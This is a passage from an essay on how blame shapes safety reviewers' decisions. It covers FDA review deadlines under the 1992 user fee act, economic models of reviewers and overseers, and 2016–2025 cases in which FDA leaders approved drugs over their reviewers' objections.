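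Under either rule, management normally proposes a release and the reviewer could have stopped it. These results therefore predict that management will get most of the blame for a harmful release, even when the reviewer had to approve it, which is roughly what happened after the Challenger and Columbia accidents. But people may see a reviewer whose approval is required as more like the member with the most votes than like one voter among several. The experiment also did not include a voter whose whole job was to judge safety.

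### Loan officers who pay for bad loans

The people in these experiments judged stories or divided small sums. *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking* (Cole, Kanz and Klapper, 2015) studied loan officers, whose jobs are closer to a reviewer's. The study recruited officers from commercial banks in India to assess real loan applications under different pay schemes. Some schemes rewarded officers for making loans, with little regard to how the loans turned out. Others paid officers for loans that borrowers repaid and penalised them for loans that went bad.

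Loan officers who had to pay for bad loans examined applications more closely, and their lending became more profitable. So penalties for harmful approvals don't always make reviewers too cautious, because reviewers can work harder instead of refusing more. The loan officers could do this because the applications contained useful information that closer reading could reveal. But the FDA reviewers who read Merrell's thirty testimonials for thalidomide could not learn much more about its safety by reading them again.

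The penalties had less effect when payment was delayed, and when officers could not lose their own money. Both conditions are normal for safety reviewers, who may not face blame for a harmful release until years later. A reviewer who gives more weight to the near future will act as if that blame were smaller than it is.

The officers also rated the same loans as less risky when their pay scheme was more permissive. The threshold formula takes the probability of harm as given. If incentives change the reviewer's estimate of that probability, a reviewer under pressure from management may let a dangerous product through while sincerely believing it to be fairly safe. Such a reviewer would have no doubts to record in a memo or admit to an inquiry. Thiokol's managers, who concluded within half an hour that the seals were probably safe enough, may be an example.

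### What the results predict for reviewers

Suppose three reviewers had the same evidence about a product that did serious harm after release. The first approved it under an approval rule. The second had a veto and never replied. The third had a veto and signed a form that said "no objection".

Omission bias and delegation both suggest that the reviewer who approved the release will receive more blame than the silent one. The difference will probably be smaller than in the tennis story, because the reviewer meant no harm, caused it only indirectly and did not propose the release.

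The silent reviewer should receive the least blame, unless a memo or unsent e-mail, like Rodney Rocha's at NASA, shows that the silence was a choice. A duty to object would also make the silence harder to excuse. Outsiders may take silence for approval, as Frances Kelsey herself did when she recalled the enema application.

A reviewer who signs "no objection" will probably receive about as much blame as one who approves. This prediction is based on the experiment with the opt-out button and the follow-up games, in which no one was a reviewer. It is still plausible, because a signature is the first thing a reporter or a lawyer will ask for.

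Omission bias also affects the blame for a wrongful delay. A reviewer with approval power can delay a good product by doing nothing, while one with a veto has to act. The invented losses from the opening section, 3 for a harmful release and 1 for a wrongful delay, give a correct release threshold of 25 percent. Suppose that blame matches these losses, except that acts attract 1.8 times as much, as in the vaccine experiment. The threshold then falls to about 16 percent for a reviewer under an approval rule who can leave applications unanswered, and rises to about 38 percent for a reviewer with a veto who can stay silent. If both reviewers must sign a decision either way, every error comes from an act, and both thresholds return to 25 percent.

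The figure of 1.8 comes from students imagining they had children, so only the direction of these changes deserves much confidence. That direction suggests that an organisation worried about deference could keep its veto rule, rather than switch to an approval rule, and require a signed answer from the reviewer before every release. Under an approval rule, the same requirement with a deadline would discourage reviewers from delaying applications.

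The remedy is based on the assumption that reviewers keep quiet because of blame after the event. In the vaccine, tennis and money experiments, no participant had a boss or risked a promotion by objecting. The taker who let the clock run out did not have to work with the owner the next day. An employee who expects to be punished for objecting may sign "no objection" just as readily as they would have said nothing, and management would then have a document showing that the reviewer agreed.

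## 1992 to 2012: Review deadlines and models of the reviewer's reputation

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act, which Congress passed in October 1992, gave the FDA money from drug companies in return for answering their applications by target dates. If the FDA missed a date, the drug still stayed off the market, but companies, investors and members of Congress could now see that the review was late.

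### Fees and target dates

The *Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992* (U.S. Congress, 1992) charged drug companies three fees. For each application that needed clinical data, a company paid $100,000 in 1993, rising to $233,000 in 1997. It also paid yearly fees for its factories and for each prescription drug it sold that had no generic competitor. Congress planned to collect $36 million in the first year and $84 million in the fifth, all of it for reviewing drugs.

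Critics of the law feared that the FDA would come to depend on the companies it judged. The application fee did not depend on approval, though. Half of it was due when the company applied and half after the FDA sent an "action letter", which could either approve the drug or list its deficiencies. The yearly fee on each drug did depend on approval, but it was only $6,000 in 1993. The act also expired after five years, which probably gave companies more influence than the fees did. Before each renewal, the FDA worked out new targets with industry and with patient and consumer groups, according to GAO's *Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times* (2002).

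The FDA commissioner, David Kessler, had given the deadlines in letters to Congress that September. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* lists them as 12 months for a standard drug and six for a "priority" drug, which the FDA expects to be much better than existing treatments. The 1997 renewal began lowering the standard target to 10 months. *Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992* (1992), a memo to clients from the law firm Hyman, Phelps & McNamara, reported that the agency would hire 600 people. Kessler expected them to cut the approval time from 20 months to 12 for most drugs, and from 11 to six for breakthroughs such as AIDS and cancer drugs.

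No law requires the FDA to meet the dates, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The agency had routinely exceeded the legal limit of 180 days that had been in place since 1962. The new targets came with a yearly report to Congress on whether the FDA was meeting them. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who studies the agency, told Harvard Magazine that missing a date mainly hurts its reputation, because investors, financial analysts and patient groups start to criticise it.

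In the opening section's example, tripling the blame for a wrongful delay corrected an overly cautious reviewer's release threshold. The target dates could have had the same effect, but only if the reviewer had to either approve the drug or miss the date. A reviewer could also meet the date by sending a letter listing deficiencies, which left the company with no missed date to complain about. The act therefore increased the blame for giving no answer, with little change in the blame for refusing.

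### Shorter reviews

Approval times fell sharply after 1992.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Average approval time, new drugs | 31.3 months (1985–92) | 20.8 months (1993–96) |
| Median approval time, standard drugs | 27 months (1993) | 14 months (2001) |
| Median approval time, priority drugs | 21 months (1993) | 6 months (2001) |
| Standard applications approved in the first round of review | 54% (1998) | 37% (2001) |

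The averages come from Cantor's (1997) report for Congress, *Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992*, and the other figures come from GAO. Cantor credited the user fees with the improvement. He also noted that trials in people had lengthened from 4.4 years in the 1970s to 6.1 years in the early 1990s, so the extra testing added more time than the faster reviews saved.

The deadlines may have done little to shorten the average review. Carpenter and his colleagues found that the average review became 3.3 months shorter for every 100 people the FDA added, and that this effect was already visible several years before 1992, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *PDUFA "has no impact on approval times"* (2003). They found no other effect of the act on the average. If they are right, hiring reviewers shortens reviews more than setting deadlines does. The user fees did pay for many of the new reviewers,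 and the staff reviewing drugs and biological products grew from about 1,300 in 1993 to about 2,300 in 2001.

FDA staff working on food, medical devices and other matters outside drug review fell from 7,736 in 1992 to 6,571 in 2000, partly because the agency had to keep up its own spending on drug reviews to collect the fees. In 1996 it spent 23 percent more from its regular budget on the reviews than the law required, and an official told GAO that the agency had been particularly focused on meeting its goals.

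The last row of the table fits the prediction that reviewers would answer on time without necessarily approving the drug. Reviewers who finished late in the review cycle could send an "approvable" letter, which promised approval once the company resolved certain issues. This met the target and started another round of review. Both the FDA and the industry acknowledged that applications were going through more rounds so that the agency could meet its target dates. For standard drugs with a new active ingredient, the median approval time rose from about 13 months in 1998 to about 20 in 2000 and 2001.

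Frances Kelsey had also gained time by calling the thalidomide application incomplete, but she needed the time to keep the drug off the market. Reviewers in 2001 did not have that worry and sent their letters to avoid missing their deadlines.

### The FDA against Europe and Canada

The drug lag argument of the 1970s depended on comparisons with Britain, where new drugs arrived sooner. Downing, Aminawung and colleagues (2012), in *Regulatory Review of Novel Therapeutics*, compared the FDA with the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and Health Canada and found the FDA faster than both. Their sample covered approvals from 2001 to 2010. According to HMP Global Learning Network, the FDA approved 225 new drugs in the sample, the EMA 186 and Health Canada 99, and 72 drugs were approved by all three.

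*FDA Reviews New Drug Applications Faster than European, Canadian Regulators* (2012), a statement by the Pew Charitable Trusts, which paid for the research, gives median review times of 322 days at the FDA, 366 in Europe and 393 in Canada. Of the drugs approved in both the United States and Europe, 64 percent reached Americans first, a median of 96 days earlier. Of those approved in both the United States and Canada, nearly 86 percent reached Americans first, a median of 355 days earlier.

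Critics replied that the FDA stops its clock while a company fixes the problems the agency has found. Gaffney (2012), in *Researchers*, reports that two of the researchers, Joseph Ross and Nicholas Downing, answered by counting the whole period, and that the FDA was still the fastest. This is more surprising because the FDA asked for more work, approving 62 percent of the drugs in the first round of review, against 96 percent in Europe. The FDA also had the widest range of review times, from fewer than 80 days for the cancer drug Gleevec to nearly four years for some other drugs.

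All three agencies require approval before a drug can be sold, so the approval rule alone can't explain why their speeds differ. The comparison also weakens the claim that an American reviewer's fear of blame must produce a lag. It does not show that the FDA was fast enough, because every agency might be too slow. The researchers left out drugs that an agency never approved, where excessive caution would do the most harm. They also did not count the years of trials that companies run to satisfy the FDA before applying. And we can't judge from a study of 2001 to 2010 whether Wardell and others were right about the 1960s.

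The American lead later grew. For cancer drugs approved between 2010 and 2019, *Cancer Therapy Approval Timings, Review Speed, and Publication of Pivotal Registration Trials* reports a median review time of 200 days at the FDA and 426 at the EMA. Companies also applied to the FDA first for 72 percent of these drugs. Lau and Seifert (2025), in *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA*, counted 583 new drugs approved by the FDA from 2013 to 2023 and 424 by the EMA. Of these, 185 were approved only in the United States and 42 only in Europe.

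Much of the difference in approval times comes from steps other than the agencies' scientific assessment. In 2019–21 the median approval took 244 days in the United States, 428 in the European Union and 447 in Switzerland, according to *An Evaluation of the Swissmedic Regulatory Framework for New Active Substances*. The agencies spent 184, 218 and 194 of those days on scientific assessment. The rest included the time companies took to answer questions and a final legal step, which took a median of 57 days in the European Union and 135 in Switzerland and does not exist at the FDA. This matters for judging reviewers, who could be equally cautious in all three places even though total approval times differ widely.

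### Approvals just before the deadline

If missing a deadline damages the FDA's reputation, some reviewers may approve a drug that they would otherwise have studied for longer. Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn tested this in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008). They collected the approval times of drugs with a new active ingredient that the FDA had reviewed between 1950 and 2004, then counted later withdrawals from the market, "black box" warnings (the most severe kind on an American label) and cases in which the company stopped selling a particular dose or form.

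After 1992, approvals bunched in the two months before the target date, which they had not done in the previous four decades. A drug was 2.7 times as likely to be approved in those two months as in the two months after the date. Harvard Magazine reports that drugs approved just before the date were three times as likely as other drugs to be withdrawn, twice as likely to have a dose or form discontinued, and two to seven times as likely to receive a black box warning.

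Reviewers might take longest over the most worrying drugs, whose approvals would then cluster near the deadline for reasons unrelated to it. The researchers checked whether drugs approved just before the deadline looked riskier beforehand. These drugs were no more likely to have gone to an advisory committee or to be the first of their kind, and the diseases they treated did not cause more hospital admissions. The checks can't rule out dangers that reviewers sensed but that no database records.

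FDA officials disputed the data in a letter to the journal. Carpenter and his colleagues acknowledged errors and published corrected results, but maintained that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems. The exact ratios deserve little confidence because the FDA withdraws few drugs, and moving a handful from one group to the other can change the result considerably. The evidence that approvals bunch just before deadlines is much stronger because it includes every approval, not only the ones that went wrong.

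In 2012 Carpenter returned to the question with Jacqueline Chattopadhyay, Susan Moffitt and Clayton Nall in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*. They again found that approvals piled up before deadlines and that the drugs approved then had more safety problems. Records from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that this happened because the deadline cut short the discussion at the end of a review.

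Some reviewers did complain. In a 1998 survey by the consumer group Public Citizen, FDA physicians reported that they had opposed 27 drugs the agency had approved in the previous three years. Lurie, who worked for Public Citizen, cited the survey in *GAO Report Backs Link Between Drug User Fees and Higher Rate* (2002). The group had criticised the user fees for years, and the number alone is not enough to tell whether the physicians were right or whether a deadline had played any part.

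### Withdrawals and breakthrough drugs

GAO compared how often drugs approved by the FDA were later withdrawn for safety reasons. The rate was 1.56 percent for drugs approved from 1993 to 1996 and 5.34 percent for those approved from 1997 to 2000. Over longer periods the rate barely changed, from 3.10 percent in the eight years before the act to 3.47 percent in the eight years after. FDA officials objected that the four-year figures depended on very few withdrawals. The objection is reasonable, because the rate in the first four years under the act was half the earlier rate, and that doesn't prove that deadlines make drugs safer. However, the newest drugs had been on sale for only a year or two when GAO counted, so more withdrawals may have followed.

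Faster approval also helps people. Tomas Philipson, Ernst Berndt and colleagues compared this benefit with the harm from unsafe drugs in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008). They estimated that earlier access to drugs under the act had saved patients 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that the drugs later withdrawn had taken away at most about 56,000. If these figures are roughly right, deadlines could have caused some harmful releases and still have done more good than harm. But the calculation attributes the faster reviews to the act, and Carpenter's work on staffing suggests that part of the improvement had begun earlier.

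In 2012, Congress tried another way of speeding up drug approval. A company can ask the FDA to designate its drug a "breakthrough therapy" if it has strong early evidence that the drug treats a serious disease better than existing treatments. Senior officials then advise the company on its trials and may read parts of the application as they arrive. The legal standard for approval stays the same.

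Chandra, Kao and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Incentives for Innovation*, compared drugs that received the FDA's breakthrough therapy designation with similar drugs from before and after its introduction in 2012. The designation shortened clinical development by 23 percent, and the designated drugs had no more reported adverse events per patient than comparable drugs. One of the researchers worked at the FDA, and matching cannot make two sets of drugs fully equivalent. Chandra and colleagues cite two earlier studies that linked shorter reviews to more adverse events and two that found no link.

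The two reforms put different pressures on a reviewer. A target date limits how long the reviewer can study evidence the company has already gathered, while the breakthrough programme helps the company gather the right evidence sooner. A reviewer who has spent years advising a company may find it harder to reject its drug.

### Carpenter's model of when to stop waiting

Most of the argument about drug regulation treats a release as a choice between yes and no. Carpenter's *Protection without Capture* (2004) treats it as a choice between yes and not yet. Evidence about a drug's danger arrives over time, and the regulator keeps revising its estimate. Approval is hard to undo, because taking a drug off the market amounts to admitting a mistake. The regulator therefore approves only when

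value of approving now ≥ value of waiting for more evidence.

A simple case shows how this changes the release threshold. Use the same invented losses as before, with 3 for a harmful release and 1 for losing a good drug. Suppose that one more trial would settle whether the drug is harmful, but that patients would lose a fraction w of a good drug's benefit in the meantime. Let F be the blame for missing the target date. The reviewer should approve now if

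(1 − p) − 3p ≥ (1 − p)(1 − w) − F, which is the same as p ≤ (w + F) / (3 + w).

If waiting destroys the whole benefit and there is no deadline, w is 1, F is 0 and the threshold is 25 percent, as in the opening section. If waiting loses only a quarter of the benefit, the threshold is about 8 percent. A reviewer using that threshold holds back a drug with a 15 percent chance of serious harm, which may look too cautious to someone who forgets that the drug can still be approved later. A penalty of 0.4 for missing the date raises the threshold to 20 percent, so the reviewer now approves the same drug.

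Carpenter and Justin Grimmer developed a fuller model of deadline penalties and found that errors grow faster than the penalty. Doubling the penalty could make the error four times as large, or more.

Carpenter and Ting note that in their 2004 model, a good product is always approved eventually, though perhaps late. Patients can still die during the delay, and a small company can run out of money. Under a veto rule, the reviewer cannot delay a product by doing nothing, because each extra month requires another objection, with reasons, and perhaps a dispute with the company.

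### Aghion and Tirole on approving without checking

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished the right to decide from actual control over the decision. A boss has the formal right to choose a project, but a subordinate may know more about the projects and has slightly different aims. A boss who has not learned enough to choose usually does best to accept the subordinate's proposal, and the subordinate then has the real authority.

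Let E be the probability that the boss finds out which project is best and e the probability that the subordinate does. The number α measures how well their interests match. It is the fraction of the full benefit that the boss can expect from the subordinate's favourite project. If the full benefit is 1, the boss expects

E + (1 − E) × e × α − the cost of checking.

With a cost of E²/2, the boss does best by setting E = 1 − eα. If the subordinate is well informed (e = 0.9) and their interests match closely (α = 0.9), the boss checks enough to have only a 19 percent chance of finding the answer independently. If α is 0.3 instead, the chance rises to 73 percent.

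A safety reviewer with the power of approval is like a boss, and the company is like a subordinate who knows the product. Reviewers who trust the company will rationally check less and sign, even if they fear no one. Similarly, the Federal Aviation Administration relied on Boeing's own employees because they knew the aircraft best. But a reviewer who has stopped checking is unlikely to notice when the company's interests change.

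Overwork, like trust, leads reviewers to check less, because it leaves them less time. After 1997 the FDA promised companies more meetings during drug development. According to GAO, reviewers estimated that one comprehensive meeting took between 125 and 545 hours of staff time. The agency scheduled 1,361 meetings of all kinds in 2001.

The default matters only when the reviewer has learned nothing about the application. In the model, the boss accepts a proposal because it is good on average. A reviewer who thinks the average product is too dangerous would not sign an unread application, so an approval rule would keep the product off the market, whereas under a veto rule it would be released regardless of the reviewer's view.

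### Leaver on complaints

In Clare Leaver's model, discussed in the opening section, regulators try to avoid criticism, and they know that a company will complain about an unfairly strict decision but not an unfairly lenient one.

A simplified version of her argument needs three quantities. Let q be the probability that a strict decision would be a mistake, s the loss the regulator feels from any mistake, and R the damage to the regulator's reputation when somebody exposes one. A strict decision costs q × (s + R) on average, and a lenient one costs (1 − q) × s. The regulator is strict only if

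q ≤ s / (2s + R).

A regulator with no concern for reputation decides strictly whenever a strict decision is more likely to be right than wrong. If R is as large as s, the regulator must be two thirds sure that a strict decision is right. This higher threshold harms the public even when nobody has bribed or threatened anyone.

Drug reviewers differ from electricity regulators because harm from a lenient decision can come to light without the company's help. Patients fall ill, doctors write to journals, and senators hold hearings. So the same reasoning can make a drug reviewer too strict, depending on which mistake is more likely to become public. The target dates made delays easier to criticize. Before 1992, a company with a delayed drug had to persuade people that the drug was good and the delay unreasonable, but afterwards it could simply show that the agency had missed its target date.

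When a reviewer works inside a company, management learns of every objection and can complain immediately. Outsiders may never connect a later harm to the reviewer's silence. By Leaver's logic, the reviewer then has a strong incentive to defer to management.

### Fox and Van Weelden on the overseer with a veto

Justin Fox and Richard Van Weelden's *Partisanship and the Effectiveness of Oversight* (2010) presents a model built specifically for a veto rule. An executive proposes a policy and an overseer can veto it. Both have some private information about whether the policy is right, and both want to look competent.

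An overseer who vetoes reveals a disagreement with the executive. If the executive is usually right, the public will suspect that the overseer is the one who got it wrong. This can be worked out with Bayes' rule. Let r be the probability, before the decision, that the overseer is an expert. Let x be how often an expert's information conflicts with the executive's proposal and y how often a non-expert's does. If the overseer vetoes whenever there is a conflict, the public's belief after a veto is

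r × x / (r × x + (1 − r) × y).

Suppose the executive is right 80 percent of the time, an expert overseer 90 percent and a non-expert 50 percent, and that r, the public's initial estimate of the chance that the overseer is an expert, is one half. An expert's information will conflict with the proposal 26 percent of the time and a non-expert's 50 percent. After a veto based on such a conflict, the public lowers its estimate to 34 percent.

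Suppose an overseer doesn't know which type they are and has information that conflicts with a proposed release. The chance that the release is harmful is about 37 percent. With the losses used earlier, the correct threshold is 25 percent, so the overseer should veto. If the overseer instead keeps quiet and the public takes silence for agreement, the public's belief rises to 64 percent if the release goes well and falls to 17 percent if it goes badly. The average is 47 percent, compared with 34 percent after a veto. Keeping quiet is therefore better on average for the overseer's reputation, even though everyone will find out if the release does harm.

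The result depends on the executive's record. If the executive were wrong more often than right, experts would disagree with the executive more often than non-experts would, and an overseer could look clever by vetoing too much. A reviewer at a company with a long run of safe releases has the strongest reason to stay silent. NASA's safety staff were in roughly this position before the loss of Columbia.

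Fox and Van Weelden's main result is that oversight can improve when the overseer is partisan, meaning that they also care how the executive looks. An overseer who gains when the executive looks bad is more willing to veto, which can offset the reluctance to veto that a neutral overseer would have. An employee whose salary and shares depend on management's success has the opposite interest, and would be even more reluctant to veto than a neutral overseer.

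### Comparing the predictions

Carpenter modeled an approval rule, and Fox and Van Weelden modeled a veto rule. Leaver wrote about decisions on electricity prices, and Aghion and Tirole wrote about firms. The table extends each model to both rules.

| Model | Reviewer under an approval rule | Reviewer under a veto rule | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter | Waits for more evidence, and approves good products late | Has to keep objecting to gain time | Timing of FDA approvals before and after 1992 |
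| Aghion and Tirole | Signs without checking if the company seems trustworthy | Stays silent without checking | Laboratory experiments on bosses and subordinates |
| Leaver | Avoids whichever mistake is likelier to cause complaints | Does the same, but every objection annoys management | State regulators of electricity prices |
| Fox and Van Weelden | Can delay without openly disagreeing | Objects too rarely if management is usually right | None on release decisions |

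Carpenter's model has been tested most directly. Approvals bunch before target dates, as one would expect if missing a date is damaging. The bunching doesn't rule out the other models, though, because Leaver's regulators would also approve before a date that triggers complaints.

Ernst Fehr, Holger Herz and Tom Wilkening tested Aghion and Tirole's ideas in *The Lure of Authority* (2013), in which players could keep the right to decide or hand it over. Players often kept it even when giving it up would have earned them more, and those who kept it put in more effort than was worthwhile for them. If reviewers behave like these players, the formal power to approve would lead them to check more than the model predicts. However, the players were deciding about their own money and, unlike reviewers, did not have many other files to read.

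Nobody has tested the models by giving similar reviewers an approval rule in some cases and a veto rule in others. The FDA uses an approval rule for drug sales and a veto rule for clinical trials, but the risks differ so much that any difference in reviewers' caution might be sensible.

The models' predictions differ most for a reviewer who holds approval power and works for the developer. In Carpenter's model, this reviewer would be careful because approval is hard to take back. In Aghion and Tirole's, the reviewer would sign if management seemed competent and well-meaning. In Leaver's, the reviewer would sign if management's complaints were the only ones likely to be heard. Knowing how much such reviewers check, and who learns of their mistakes, would help more in choosing between these predictions than knowing which rule they work under.

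### Companies that anticipate the reviewer

All of this takes the products as given. Carpenter and Ting built a model in which a company decides whether to run another test, submit its product or give up, knowing how the regulator will react. The company has a private estimate of the product's quality. The regulator sees only the test results, and approves if

expected quality ≥ k.

The number k is the extra assurance the regulator demands, and it corresponds to the reviewer's caution. Carpenter and Ting interpret it as the assurance that a legislature afraid of a disaster would insist on.

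Suppose some companies believe their product has a 25 percent chance of succeeding in any test and others believe theirs has a 12.5 percent chance, in each case based on the equivalent of eight earlier trials, and that k is 28 percent. One successful test raises the estimate to 3/9, or 33 percent, for the better product and to 2/9, or 22 percent, for the worse one, so only the better product exceeds k. But the regulator can't tell which product it has been sent. It will approve only if it thinks there is at least a 52 percent chance that it has the better one, and that depends on which companies would have submitted after one success.

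Companies with good private information tend to submit early, and those with worse information run more tests or withdraw. The regulator can deter companies from submitting the worst products but cannot screen out those just below the standard. Harmful releases should be more common among large companies, for whom tests are cheap, when testing has been short, and among small companies when it has been long.

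A higher cost of submitting makes a submission more credible, so the regulator approves more readily and releases harmful products more often. In principle, user fees could have had this effect. But the $100,000 fee was tiny beside the average cost of developing a drug, which Hyman, Phelps & McNamara put at $275 million, so it can't have deterred many companies with a doubtful product.

Carpenter and Ting tested the prediction about company size on about 25 years of FDA decisions on drugs with new active ingredients, using two measures of harmful release. They restricted the sample step by step to resemble the model's conditions. They found consistent support for the less obvious half of the prediction, that larger companies have fewer harmful releases under some conditions. Other explanations are possible, such as large companies being better at running long trials.

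The test measures how companies respond, not whether k was too high, but it does affect how to read the other evidence on reviewers. If a reviewer becomes known for being strict, companies will stop submitting weak products, and the reviewer will approve a larger share of submissions. The approval rate could therefore make this reviewer look deferential, and make a lenient reviewer who attracts weak products and refuses some of them look cautious.

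## 2016 to 2026: FDA leaders who overruled their reviewers

The models in the previous section mostly treat the regulator as one person who reads the evidence and then decides. At the FDA, the reviewer and the decision-maker can be different people. Several times since 2016, a senior official has approved a drug that its reviewers wanted to refuse. Such an override, a management decision that goes against the reviewer's recommendation, usually leaves a written record at the FDA, so if the drug turns out badly, anyone can see who objected. That record could spare the reviewer much of the blame for a harmful release.

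### Who signs and who objects

Staff from several disciplines write separate reviews of a new drug, and their supervisors state whether they agree. The head of the office above the reviewing division then normally signs the decision. According to Borio's *Summary Review* (2016), an employee who disagrees writes a statement to the manager one level above the person who made the decision. That manager must answer in writing, and the employee can appeal as far as the director of the centre responsible for all drugs or for all vaccines and gene therapies. After that, an agency board can check whether the centre followed its process and heard the objection, but it does not rule on the science.

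The FDA publishes its reviews of the drugs it approves. For example, the cover sheet of *BLA Integrated Clinical and Clinical Pharmacology Review Memorandum* (Singer and Wang, 2024), which assessed a gene therapy, names both reviewers and three supervisors. Reviews of refused drugs normally stay private, so it is much easier to find out about a leader who approved a drug against reviewers' advice than about one who refused a drug reviewers wanted to approve.

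### Eteplirsen

Duchenne muscular dystrophy affects about one in 3,600 boys, whose muscles lack the protein dystrophin. They lose the ability to walk and usually die between their teens and their thirties. In 2016 the FDA had not yet approved any drug for the disease. Sarepta Therapeutics had designed eteplirsen to make muscles produce a shortened dystrophin in about 13 percent of patients.

Sarepta wanted accelerated approval, which lets the FDA accept a laboratory measure that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, provided the company runs further trials. Its main study had only 12 boys. In a later trial, 48 weeks of treatment raised dystrophin by an average of about 0.3 percent of the normal level, and only one of 12 patients gained more than 1 percent. Boys who had taken the drug for about three and a half years were declining much like untreated patients. The review team unanimously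 recommended refusal, and an advisory committee voted 7 to 6 against accelerated approval.

Ellis Unger ran the office that would normally have signed the decision. Janet Woodcock, who was two levels above him as head of the drug centre, made it instead. She told the agency's board that she had been leaning toward approval since 2014. On 4 May 2016, before the reviewers had finished even their draft reviews, she told them she intended to approve the drug.

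Woodcock argued that nobody knew the smallest amount of dystrophin that could help patients. Many of the published studies could not reliably measure levels below 10 percent, and some patients with about 10 percent had mild disease. She also noted that boys whose mutation may let their muscles make traces of dystrophin keep walking about two years longer than others. Unger wanted levels of 10 percent or more, according to Pink Sheet's *Exondys Approval*. He accepted that a tiny increase might help some patients but did not think this met the "reasonably likely" standard. He and the review team wanted Sarepta to test much higher doses.

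Unger appealed in July. The board, which Luciana Borio chaired as acting chief scientist, concluded that he had been able to make his case. But it called Woodcock's early involvement troubling and feared that her involvement had discouraged debate. Borio added her own view that the data did not support approval. She also pointed out that Unger's scientific objection had never been formally reviewed. Only Woodcock had considered its substance, and she had settled it "in her own favor". The board asked the commissioner, Robert Califf, to review the science himself or appoint experts to do so.

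Califf deferred to Woodcock, though he warned that the weaknesses of the eteplirsen studies should not set a broad precedent, according to Lincoln Daily News. BioCentury's *Califf gives rationale for deferring Sarepta decision* (2016) reports that he later said a political appointee should not be deciding on individual products. So the FDA as a whole works under an approval rule, but the appeal gave Califf something closer to a veto, and the drug went on sale because he chose not to step in.

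The FDA required Sarepta only to test whether higher doses of eteplirsen work better, not to show that the drug slows the disease (BioPharma Dive, 2025). In 2025 two similar Sarepta drugs missed the main goal of their confirmatory trial. The FDA is still considering full approval for both, with a decision due by 28 February 2027 (Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy, *FDA Accepts sNDAs to Review Traditional Approval for AMONDYS 45*, 2026).

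The consumer group Public Citizen blamed Woodcock for the approval, accused Califf of cowardice and stressed that the scientists had objected. Before the decision, however, the reviewers had faced most of the anger. Unger received 2,792 emails urging approval, and some letters to the agency abused the review staff.

### Aducanumab

FDA reviewers disagreed about aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. Biogen stopped two identical trials early because the drug seemed to be failing, but one of them met its goal when more data were included. The clinical reviewers thought the results supported full approval. RAPS reported that the statistician Tristan Massie found "no compelling, substantial evidence" that the drug worked. *A Case Study in What Can Go Wrong* (Emerson, 2022) reports that ten advisory committee members voted against the drug, none voted for it and one abstained.

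Senior officials met on 26 April 2021 to consider giving aducanumab accelerated approval on the grounds that it clears amyloid plaques from the brain. Fierce Biotech's *New FDA papers reveal internal split over Biogen's Aduhelm approval* reports that Patrizia Cavazzoni, who now ran the drug centre, and the heads of the biologics and cancer centres supported the idea. Sylva Collins, the head of biostatistics, opposed it. According to BioPharma Dive, Peter Stein, who ran the Office of New Drugs, wrote that patients were desperate for treatments that could slow the disease. The FDA approved the drug on 7 June.

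Drug Discovery & Development's *Why FDA's approval of aducanumab was unprecedented* reports that three members of the advisory committee resigned. Medicare then limited coverage mostly to patients in trials, and Biogen gave up the drug in 2024.

Critics also blamed staff who had supported aducanumab. Six months before the approval, Public Citizen (2020) complained that working closely with Biogen had compromised senior staff and clinical reviewers, and it named Billy Dunn, who supervised the review. Staff of two congressional committees, including the House Committee on Oversight and Reform (2022), later investigated the approval and published a report. Massie's and Collins's objections were on record, but the clinical team had favoured approval, so the record did not support blaming only the leaders.

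### Elevidys

Elevidys, Sarepta's gene therapy for Duchenne, makes the body produce a miniature dystrophin. Peter Marks, who ran the biologics centre and had supported aducanumab, overruled his staff on Elevidys twice.

In 2023 the clinical, statistical and pharmacology teams recommended refusing Elevidys because they thought exploratory analyses of four- and five-year-olds were not enough, according to Pink Sheet's *Sarepta's Elevidys*. CBER's Peter Marks granted accelerated approval for that age group alone, and Pink Sheet's *Elevidys' Age-Restricted Indication Not Negotiable, CBER's Peter Marks Told Sarepta* reports that he refused to negotiate the age limit.

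The confirmatory trial then failed. BioPharma Dive reported that three review teams and two top officials recommended rejecting Sarepta's next application. In June 2024 Marks overruled them, granting full approval for patients aged four and over who could walk and accelerated approval for those who could not. He relied on the totality of the evidence, according to Pink Sheet's *Déjà Vu*.

In 2025 two teenagers who could no longer walk died of liver failure after receiving Elevidys. Both belonged to the group that Marks had added against his staff's advice. The FDA restricted the label, a step that Fierce Biotech's *Sarepta pushes for full approval of Duchenne drugs despite missed confirmatory trial* (2025) reported in advance. The reviewers had objected mainly to the weak evidence of benefit, so the deaths do not show that they foresaw this danger. But a small risk of death is much harder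 to accept when a treatment may not work.

Marks left the agency in spring 2025 after a dispute over vaccines. That February, before the deaths became public, Public Citizen's *Failed Trials, Yet Full Approval of a DMD Gene Therapy* (2025) had blamed both approvals on a director who overruled the agency's scientists.

| Drug | Reviewers' advice | Who approved it | What happened | Whom critics blamed |
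|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eteplirsen, 2016 | Refuse | Woodcock, with Califf deferring | Still on sale in late 2025, with no trial showing that it slows the disease | Woodcock and Califf |
| Aducanumab, 2021 | Clinical team for approval, statisticians against | Senior leaders, most of them in agreement | Biogen gave it up in 2024 | Agency leaders and the supervisor of the review |
| Elevidys, 2023 and 2024 | Refuse, both times | Marks | Two deaths and a restricted label in 2025 | Marks |

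### The case for overruling

Woodcock, the head of the FDA's drug centre, told the eteplirsen advisory committee that reviewers put much of their effort into not approving drugs that don't work. She said they gave little thought to "failing to approve a drug that actually works", a mistake that mostly harms patients. Milton Friedman had made a similar complaint from outside the agency. She thought her staff had been too conservative about accelerated approval for years.

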